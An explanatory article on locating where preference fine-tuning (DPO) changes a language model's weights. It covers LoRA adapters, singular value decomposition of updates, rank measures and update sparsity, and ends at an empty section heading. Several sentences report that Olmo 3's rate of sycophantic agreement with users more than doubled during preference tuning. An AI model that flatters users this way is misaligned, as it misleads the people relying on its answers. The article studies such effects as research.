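# Locating where preference fine-tuning changes a model's parameters

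## Background: preference fine-tuning and what it means to locate a change

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use many such pairs to adjust the model until it favours the better kind of answer. Together with other training, this turns a program that continues text into an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. The adjustment changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes. Anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which ones changed. Subtraction alone cannot establish whether the largest changes are the ones that make the model helpful or harmless.

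### The weights and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. The vectors a model computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input, while its weights change only during training.

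Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. In the attention part, the query matrix turns the stream at the current token into a query, and the key matrix turns the stream at each token so far into a key. How well the query matches a key determines how much the current token draws on that key's token. The value matrix extracts the information to carry over, and the attention output matrix adds it to the stream. In the MLP of most recent models, the up matrix expands the stream vector into a much longer one, the gate matrix controls which of its entries contribute, and the down matrix compresses the result and adds it back to the stream.

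Five of these seven matrices therefore read from the stream, and two, the attention output and the down matrix, write to it. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) call the query and key matrices direct reads. They call the value, gate and up matrices internal reads, because what these matrices read can return to the stream only through a matrix that writes to it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and an MLP 14,336 wide. Its layers contain 224 matrices with about seven billion weights in total, roughly four fifths of them in the MLPs. A finding that most of the changed weights lie in the MLPs would therefore mean little on its own, since the MLPs hold most of the weights.

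Individual weights are also an awkward unit for locating a change. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour the same. Nothing in the architecture makes any one number in the stream special. This is one reason researchers often look for directions, which are weighted combinations of those numbers.

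### Preference pairs

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it.

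Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a public collection of such pairs, with one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, the workers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* reply, so training must treat the other reply as preferred. The team gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

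These labels are rough. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. The two halves of the data also conflict. A model trained on one half to predict human choices did much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on both could predict choices in both. The split is useful for studying weights because one can train on each half alone and compare what changes.

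Many newer preference datasets contain no human choices. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data used to train Olmo 3, an open model family. For 125,000 of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a far smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user seems to believe) more than doubled during preference fine-tuning. So the weight changes from this stage need not all promote helpfulness or harmlessness, and some may produce habits that nobody intended to teach.

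### From comparisons to a training signal

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, collect people's choices, and train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. They usually assume that the probability of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its own answers score well, with a penalty for drifting from the supervised version. The penalty, weighted by a constant β, keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

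Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model and the reinforcement learning can both go. The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form: take the supervised model's probability for an answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of a ratio, the new model's probability for the answer over the old model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one compares two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

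L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π(y⁺|x) is the probability it gives to the whole preferred answer. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the supervised model from which training starts. Each logarithm therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered one answer's probability. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's.

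At the first step π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. For the loss to fall to about 0.31, the difference between the logarithms has to reach 10 when β is 0.1, but only 2 when β is 0.5. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off.

Each training pair pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Rafailov and colleagues show that this push is strongest where the model still ranks the two in the wrong order. The loss does not specify which layers, matrices or directions should change, so the location of the changes depends on the gradients, the optimiser and the data.

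### The weight difference and the adapter

For any one matrix, the weight difference ΔW is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the original matrix W. Given an input vector x, the fine-tuned matrix outputs (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx, so fine-tuning adds ΔWx to the original matrix's output for the same input. Singular value decomposition of ΔW can then rank directions by the size of this addition.

Many experimenters do not change W at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing it and training a small addition beside it, a low-rank adapter:

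W + (α/r) · BA

B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide one with r rows, and α/r is a fixed scaling factor. Because B starts at zero, the adapter has no effect when training begins. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, ΔW has almost 17 million entries, but an adapter with r = 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers. Such an adapter can change the output along at most eight independent directions. After training, one can add the scaled product to W and store the result as an ordinary matrix.

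An adapter is convenient for this research because it provides ΔW without any subtraction, but the choice of where to attach it limits where changes can appear. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained adapters with DPO on HH-RLHF and attached them only to the query and value matrices. A map of those updates must show no change in the MLPs, even if training on the same data would have changed the MLP weights had they been trainable.

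### Isolating the preference stage

Most released assistants went through supervised fine-tuning before anyone showed them a preference pair. The difference between the base model and the preference-tuned model is then a sum:

W_DPO − W_base = (W_SFT − W_base) + (W_DPO − W_SFT)

Only the last bracket represents the change from preference fine-tuning, and it can be much smaller than the other. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94% of the stored weights, while the DPO stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had changed fewer than a fifth.

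Ruscio and Thompson give an example of what the sum can hide. They measured how closely changes in the query and key matrices align with the main directions of the activations those matrices read, on a scale where a random change would score 1. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the change from the base model to the supervised model scored 1.71 and the change from the base model to the DPO model scored 1.70, which would suggest that DPO contributed little. But DPO's own change, found by subtracting the supervised checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint, scored 2.67. For Tülu 3, the corresponding scores were 2.17, 2.18 and 2.08, so the sum is not always misleading, but one needs the intermediate checkpoint to find out.

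Changes in behaviour can be misattributed in the same way. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-trained models were on average worse than their base models at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Someone comparing only the first and last versions might well have attributed it to preference tuning.

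Some developers release the checkpoints from immediately before and after preference training. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, lists matching base, supervised and DPO checkpoints for the Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr and SmolLM2 families. Even in these families, the final release can be the wrong model to use. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers after DPO, so subtracting the base model from the finished model gives the combined change from three stages. The Olmo 3 developers report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that they started this last stage from the DPO model because starting from the supervised model gave worse results. If a developer releases only the base and finished models, subtraction can't isolate the change from preference training. Researchers can instead run the training themselves. For *How Does DPO Reduce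 Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues applied DPO directly to four pretrained models.

### Three meanings of "where"

Even with a clean ΔW, "where did the model change?" can mean three things. It can mean which weights moved most, which can be read directly from ΔW. It can mean what the change encodes, that is, whether someone could tell from ΔW what data or goal produced it, or what subject it concerns. It can also mean which part of the change causes the new behaviour. Answering that takes a causal test, an experiment that removes, transplants or restricts part of the change and then measures what the model does.

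Suppose a café closes for a weekend refit, and on Monday the queue moves twice as fast. The paint took the most labour and materials, since the decorators covered every wall. Someone who wanted to know who designed the refit would look at the lettering on the menu, which matches the designer's other cafés. Neither the paint nor the lettering affects the queue. The queue may move faster because somebody put the cups on a shelf beside the coffee machine, which the owner could check by moving them back to their old place for a morning. Or it may move faster because of a dozen small rearrangements that each save a second.

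All of these points apply to language models too. In a pilot with six adapters, Paul could distinguish training on reversed harmlessness preferences from training on reversed helpfulness preferences by the shape of the updates, but not by their size. Ruscio and Thompson found strongly oriented changes in the query and key matrices, yet adaptation still worked when they confined it to any single group of matrices. Yang and colleagues found that the neurons most closely tied to toxic language accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect against toxicity, depending on the model, even though they are an obvious place to expect it.

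Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. Paul wants to audit adapters. A platform that hosts them could inspect each one's weights on upload instead of running the model on test prompts, which is slow and which a dishonest uploader can game. For this, it is enough that the weights encode what the training was for, provided the link to harmful behaviour holds up. Yang and colleagues want to explain alignment, especially why safety training fails against jailbreaks and further fine-tuning, so they need to identify causes. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that training could be made more efficient by updating only the weights likely to change anyway. The problem is hardest for a developer who hopes to protect a model's refusals by freezing some of its weights, because the refusals may depend on weights other than those that changed most.

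## How singular value decomposition ranks the directions of an update

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the weight difference ΔW for a single down matrix has almost 59 million entries, and reading them reveals very little. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple parts, sorted from largest to smallest. Researchers usually mean the first few parts when they refer to the directions that changed most.

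### The parts of an update

Whether ΔW comes from subtraction or from an adapter's scaled product (α/r) · BA, its decomposition has the form

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are positive numbers in descending order. Each vᵢ is a vector in the matrix's input space, and each uᵢ is a vector in its output space. All these vectors have length 1, and those within each set are perpendicular to one another. An adapter of rank r has at most r parts, while a fully fine-tuned matrix can have thousands.

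Multiplying by an input x makes the role of each piece clear:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + …

The dot product vᵢᵀx measures how much of the pattern vᵢ the input x contains. The update multiplies that amount by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. Of all inputs of length 1, fine-tuning changes the output most for v₁, and the change has length σ₁. Among inputs perpendicular to v₁, the same holds for v₂ and σ₂, and so on.

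A simple example is the 2×2 matrix ΔW = diag(3, 1), with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its singular vectors lie along the two axes. For the input (1, 1), the update changes the output by (3, 1). In a real model, each direction mixes thousands of coordinates and uᵢ generally differs from vᵢ, but the arithmetic is the same.

The singular vectors that are directions in the residual stream are the input vectors vᵢ for a matrix that reads from the stream, such as the query matrix, and the output vectors uᵢ for a matrix that writes to it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use singular vectors to monitor fine-tuned models. They take the output vectors of the attention output and down matrices because both matrices write to the stream.

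Paul defines the update as BA alone, although the settings imply that BA is multiplied by a scale of 2. Omitting this scale halves every singular value. The omission does no harm in that experiment, because the DPO adapters all share the same settings, but it would distort a comparison with adapters that use a different scale.

### Why B or A alone gives the wrong ranking

An adapter file stores B and A separately, but decomposing only one of them can give a misleading ranking of the update's directions, because many different pairs produce the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, since R and R⁻¹ cancel.

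Suppose the example update comes from B = diag(3, 1) and A = diag(1, 1), with a scale of 1. Choosing R = diag(1/3, 10) turns these into diag(1, 10) and diag(3, 0.1). The product is still diag(3, 1), so the model behaves as before. But the second direction is now ten times as large as the first in B, so ranking directions by B would put it first.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *W2T* when they trained networks to predict facts about an adapter, such as the attributes of its training images, from its weights. Accuracy fell sharply when they gave the networks the raw factors instead of the decomposed update.

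*NP-LoRA* (2025) proves that the input directions of BA span the same space as the rows of A, provided the columns of B are independent. So A is enough to find the inputs to which the adapter can respond, but not to find which of them have the largest effect.

In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues decomposed A alone. They compared GPT-3 adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 and found that the top directions overlapped strongly while the others did not. They suggested that the others might be mostly noise. The overlap is good evidence that the top directions were learned, since two random matrices would not share them. The inference about the other directions is weaker, because A starts as random numbers and so has r sizeable singular values even at the first step, when the update is still zero. Some of the noise in A may be left over from that start, in directions that B hardly uses.

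### A cheap route for adapters

Decomposing the product does not require building the full matrix. The standard method has four steps:

1. Factorise B into Q_B T_B and Aᵀ into Q_A T_A. This is QR factorisation: each Q has perpendicular columns of length 1, and each T is a small r × r triangular matrix.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = T_B T_Aᵀ, which is also r × r.
3. Decompose M by SVD into Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
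4. Recover the full-size vectors as U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂, and multiply the singular values by α/r.

The method is exact because BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, and multiplying by the Q matrices preserves lengths and angles. M therefore contains all the information about size.

Han and colleagues report that the computation scales with (d_out + d_in)r² + r³, where d_out and d_in are the numbers of outputs and inputs and r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this expression is about half a million, whereas a direct decomposition scales with 4,096³, or about 69 billion. In their tests, the median time per matrix fell from 73 milliseconds to 0.8, and the singular values differed by only a few parts in a million. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports memory use of a few tens of mebibytes per adapter instead of several gibibytes.

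This shortcut works only because an adapter is already a product of two thin matrices. For full fine-tuning, one has to decompose the whole weight difference or approximate its largest singular components.

### Measures of size and spread

Researchers summarize the singular values with a few numbers. Some measure the update's size, and others measure how evenly it spreads over its directions.

| Measure | Formula | Value for diag(3, 1) |
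|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 3.16 |
| Spectral norm | σ₁ | 3 |
| Share of energy in the top k | (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / Σσᵢ² | 90% for k = 1 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.11 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.75 |
| Effective rank, from their squares | the same, with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² | 1.38 |

The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, so one can compute it without any decomposition. Researchers call its square the energy of the update. In the example, the energy is 9 + 1 = 10, and the first direction accounts for nine tenths of it.

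The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is of little use here because it counts a negligible direction the same as a dominant one. Stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and tiny disturbances hardly affect it. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the example of a matrix whose singular values halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). Its ordinary rank grows with every extra direction, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

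Stable rank can still mislead because it measures every direction relative to the largest one. For diag(3, 1, 1) it is 1.22. Removing the largest direction raises it to 2, even though the update is now smaller and has one fewer direction. When training strengthens only the top direction, stable rank falls even though no other direction has shrunk.

Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, treated as shares of a whole. The entropy measures how evenly the shares are distributed, and the exponential converts it to a number of directions, so k equal singular values give exactly k. Researchers calculate the shares differently. Paul divides each singular value by the sum of all the singular values. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, square the singular values first. Tian,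 Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, use "effective rank" for a third quantity, (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ², which is 1.6 in the example. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some mathematicians use the term to mean stable rank.

So the effective rank of diag(3, 1) is 1.11, 1.38, 1.6 or 1.75, depending on the measure. The four measures keep that order for any matrix, and they agree only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

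The choice of formula can reverse which of two adapters has the higher effective rank. Suppose one adapter has a singular value of 3 and seven of 0.5, and another has three equal singular values. The second has an effective rank of 3 under both formulas. The first has 5.7 under Paul's formula but only 2.1 under Liu and colleagues', which squares the singular values, so the seven small directions contribute little. Effective ranks from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula.

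### What truncation keeps

Researchers often keep only the first k parts of the sum. The Eckart–Young theorem justifies this because it shows that no other matrix of rank k is closer to ΔW in Frobenius norm. The squared error is the sum of the discarded σᵢ², as *CSULoRA* (2026) notes when using the theorem to compress an edited update back into adapter form. Truncation therefore keeps exactly the share of energy in the top k directions. For example, cutting diag(3, 1) to one direction leaves diag(3, 0), with a squared error of 1 out of a total energy of 10.

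Tian and colleagues tried this on 18 rank-16 adapters trained for coding, mathematics or instruction following, using example answers rather than preference pairs. Keeping 90% of the energy required only 38% of the adapters' parameters. The shortened adapters averaged 68.8 on the tasks they were trained for, compared with 68.0 for the originals.

The theorem measures how close two matrices are, counting every entry equally. It doesn't guarantee that the truncated model's answers will be close to the original's. In this case, the small directions turned out not to be needed for the tasks tested.

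### Ties, signs and matrices of different size

Individual singular vectors are reliable only when their singular values are well separated. If noise adds 0.01 to each of the two zero entries of diag(3, 1), the singular vectors turn by only about 0.3 degrees. The same noise turns the singular vectors of diag(1.01, 1) by almost 32 degrees. When the two singular values are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular directions is equally valid, so the pair the software returns is arbitrary.

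The remedy is to compare whole groups of directions. Liu and colleagues measure the overlap between two sets of r singular vectors as

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / r

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, and U₁ and U₂ hold the two sets as columns. The result is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating the vectors within either set leaves it unchanged, so ties inside the group do no damage. A tie at the boundary still does, since it leaves open which direction belongs in the group. Chance overlap is small but not zero: two random sets of 16 directions in a 4,096-wide space overlap by about 0.004.

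The signs of singular vectors are also arbitrary. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves their product unchanged, so neither end of a singular direction is inherently positive. The sign of vᵢᵀx determines which way an input x pushes the output along uᵢ. Finding that u₁ points away from refusal therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning weakened refusals. Arbitrary signs can also distort comparisons between adapters. Paul's features include cosines between the output vectors of each adapter and those of an average healthy one, with no absolute value in the formula. Unless the software fixes a sign convention, such a feature can change from 0.9 to −0.9 even when the update is the same.

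Frobenius norms must be rescaled to compare updates to matrices of different sizes, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights when the typical change per weight stays the same. In Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the down matrix has 3.5 times as many weights as the query matrix, so its update would have a norm 1.87 times as large for the same typical change per weight. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of weights removes this effect and gives the typical change per weight.

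Measures of spread also depend on the size of the matrix. If the changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix were independent random noise, their stable rank would be around 1,000. For noise with the shape of the down matrix, it would be around 1,700. A measured stable rank is therefore more informative when compared with the figure for noise of the same shape.

Another option is to divide by the norm of the original matrix, which gives a relative change, but the result depends on which part of the original matrix is used. Hu and colleagues measured one query matrix in GPT-3, which they adapted to ordinary supervised tasks. The original matrix had a norm of 61.95 and a rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91, a change of about 11%. However, the original model had hardly used the update's four input and output directions. The part of the original matrix that lay in those directions had a norm of only 0.32,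 so the update was more than twenty times as large there.

### Weighting each direction by its inputs

None of these measures accounts for the inputs the matrix receives. A direction with a large singular value has no effect if no input contains its pattern, and the decomposition of ΔW can't show whether any input does.

The correction takes only a few lines. Because the output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of the output change for one input:

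‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + …

Averaging over many inputs replaces each (vᵢᵀx)² with its mean, which equals vᵢᵀCvᵢ. Here C is the mean of xxᵀ, a table that holds the average product of every pair of input coordinates. Direction i therefore contributes

σᵢ² · vᵢᵀCvᵢ

to the mean squared output change. The formula does not assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, since the cross terms vanish on the output side.

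C is the *uncentred* second-moment matrix, computed without subtracting the average input. An ordinary covariance matrix would give the wrong answer because a pattern present in the same amount in every input has zero variance, yet the update still changes the output every time.

Now suppose that the inputs to diag(3, 1) have mean zero, with variance 0.01 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first direction contributes 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the mean squared change in the output, and the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The second direction therefore causes about 92% of the mean squared change, although it holds only 10% of the energy. Keeping only the first direction gives the best rank-one approximation of the matrix, by the Eckart–Young theorem, but discards that 92%.

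Multiplying ΔW by the square root of C before applying SVD builds this correction into the decomposition. In the example, the product is diag(0.3, 1), which reverses the order of the directions. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that multiplying by an invertible matrix can move the stable rank anywhere from its minimum to its maximum, so an update concentrated in a few directions may have effects spread across many, or the reverse.

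Real adapters are often less extreme than the example. Tian and colleagues ran 256 training examples for each task through the unmodified models and measured each direction's contribution in their 18 adapters. They summarised the directions' shares of the total with a participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The ratio averaged about 2, compared with 16 if all 16 directions had contributed equally.

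They also made a flatter version of each adapter, with the same directions but more even singular values, and shrank the original until the Frobenius norms matched. In the median matrix, the original's mean squared output change was 2.88 times as large as the flatter version's. The two changes would have been equal if every direction had received equally strong inputs, so the large singular values must have tended to belong to directions with strong inputs.

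Ruscio and Thompson's alignment scores for query and key matrices, which average about 2, or twice chance, support the same conclusion. But the scores cover only the 50 input directions with the most variance. In a stream 4,096 wide, twice chance means those directions hold about 2.4% of the update's energy. Most of the update lies outside them, so the inputs are still worth measuring.

The result also depends on which inputs one measures. A second moment of 0.01 along the first axis could mean that every input contains a little of the pattern, or that one input in a hundred contains a full unit and the rest none. In the second case, the first direction has little effect on average, but on that one input it moves the output by 3, more than the second direction usually does. Because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, averaging over such text could easily make a direction that matters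 only for refusals look negligible. Anyone studying harmlessness should therefore measure C on harmful prompts too.

### From a layer's output to the model's behaviour

Even a correctly weighted direction describes only the change in one matrix's output, which later computation may amplify or cancel. For example, attention depends only on how well a query matches each key relative to the others, so an update to the query matrix that raises all the match scores equally leaves attention unchanged, however large the update. A tiny change can also alter which word comes next if the model had given two words almost equal probability.

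Changes also accumulate from layer to layer. After fine-tuning, a layer receives a different input x′ instead of x, because earlier layers have changed too. Its output then differs by ΔWx′ + W(x′ − x). The second term can be large even where ΔW is zero, so a layer's output may change considerably even if its weights did not.

Tian and colleagues' results show that an update that changes a model's outputs more is not necessarily more useful. When they flattened the singular values and kept their sum the same, the mean squared output change fell to about a tenth of its original size. Average scores rose from 68.0 to 72.1 on the adapters' own tasks and from 69.6 to 72.8 on other tasks. Shrinking each original update until it produced the same reduced output change led to similar gains. The original adapters were apparently too strong, and much of the change they made to the outputs did not help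 even on their own tasks.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, use a gradient to take the later layers into account. For each direction, they compute uᵢᵀGvᵢ, where G is the gradient of a loss with respect to ΔW. This estimates how much the loss would change if σᵢ grew slightly. They concluded that many directions in adapters from supervised fine-tuning were neutral or harmful. Adjusting about a thousand singular values raised accuracy on a commonsense test by up to 4.4 points. Random adjustments occasionally helped too, so an improvement alone does not prove that the gradient identified the right directions.

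The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to a singular value, and removing a direction entirely can have a different effect. The gradient's ranking of directions also depends on the loss. A direction that hardly affects performance on mathematics may strongly affect refusals, so a ranking for harmlessness needs a loss that measures how the model responds to harmful requests.

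## How widely preference fine-tuning changes the weights

The simplest thing to measure in a weight difference is how many of its entries are zero. Mukherjee and colleagues call this share the update sparsity:

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights)

The compared models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and two stored values counted as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A model stays dense after a sparse update, because the weights that training does not change keep their old values, and few of those are zero.

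### Most stored weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO stage left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They also examined models trained with related methods, such as KTO and SimPO, and with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The share of unchanged weights in the main comparison ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%.

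Each layer had a similar share of the changed weights, and so did each type of matrix. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale each part's input, hardly changed. However, counting changed weights doesn't measure how much each one changed, so the changes could still be much bigger in some layers than in others.

In two other DPO comparisons, preference training left only about 7% of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that weights change little when the training answers resemble what the model would already write, and they attribute the larger change here to the fact that neither model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on similar data. In support, they report that supervised fine-tuning of a mathematics model on its own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made almost no difference, with 68.8%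 of weights unchanged without it and 69.8% with it.

The explanation is plausible, but several of these figures come from released models that may also have differed in learning rate or length of training. Such settings affect how many weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO themselves from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 supervised checkpoint with a batch size of 32, only 63.3% of weights stayed the same.

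### Retraining only the weights that changed

If most weights are the same before and after training, training may not need to update them. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on the whole model and marked every weight that had changed by the end. They then went back to the starting checkpoint and repeated the run with the same data and settings, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero.

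The second model matched the first in 94.0% of its weights at the usual tolerance, and in all of them at a tolerance of 0.0001. The 94.0% includes the frozen weights, which match automatically because they ended the first run at their starting values and were held there in the second. If about 81% of the weights were frozen, as in the released model, only about two thirds of the remaining weights matched at the usual tolerance.

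The test scores are better evidence. The partly frozen model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning benchmarks, against 40.3 for the fully trained one, so freezing the other weights did not lower the average. But none of the benchmarks measured refusals or the quality of ordinary help. The mask also came from a finished run, so the experiment shows that the changed weights were enough for these skills but does not rule out that another set would have worked as well.

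### What bfloat16 storage hides

A bfloat16 number has 7 fraction bits, which give 128 values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, and a weight's stored value changes only if training moves it by at least about half that.

Most trainers use the Adam optimiser, which typically moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 in their retraining experiment. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 needs more than 120 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

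Many trainers keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where the smaller steps add up until they cross a rounding boundary. If the trainer instead updates the bfloat16 weights directly, steps that are too small disappear. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this effect for DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Direct bfloat16 training needed a higher learning rate to compensate, whereas training with a 32-bit copy can change every weight.

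Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, examined single steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored values did not change. A stored value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, and from the sizes of the weights alone they could predict that 95% to 98% of updates would be too small. An unchanged weight may therefore still have received an update that was too small to alter its stored value.

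Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation over whole training runs in *The Path Not Taken*. They mainly studied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, rather than preferences. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate so that more steps would cross the rounding threshold. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity mostly vanished in 32-bit precision, but performance did not improve.

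Zhu and colleagues also object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 passes more than a hundred bfloat16 values, but the rule counts it as unchanged. Any weight smaller than about 0.002 can move to a neighbouring bfloat16 value and still count as unchanged. When comparing two stored bfloat16 values, the rule can therefore only overestimate sparsity. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same.

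Mukherjee and colleagues' own appendix gives results for a much stricter tolerance, which comes close to an exact comparison:

| Model | Method | Unchanged at 0.00001 | Unchanged at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 68.1% |

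So the DPO result holds up, but some of the other figures fall sharply, and the ranking of the models changes. The choice of rule can matter just as much for reinforcement learning. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed tolerance on two models that Zhu and colleagues had also measured. They reported 77.4% for DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 53.8%. For DeepCoder, a programming model, they reported 70.3%, compared with 45.5%.

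Another explanation is specific to preference pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the gradient for a pair is the difference between the gradients for its two answers. Where the answers share words, the two gradients should largely cancel. They found that more than 90% of the entries in these difference vectors were close to zero in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They also argue that a few difficult pairs determine most of the final update, because the DPO loss gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

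This theory does not yet explain the sparsity of real checkpoints. It limits the number of changed weights to the number of decisive pairs multiplied by the number of weights each pair affects. If each pair affects a tenth of the weights, then with ten pairs the limit allows every weight to change. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately and can turn a very small gradient into a full-sized step. Cancellation and rounding may both contribute to the sparsity, but experiments that changed the precision or the learning rate directly support only rounding.

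### The same places, different changes

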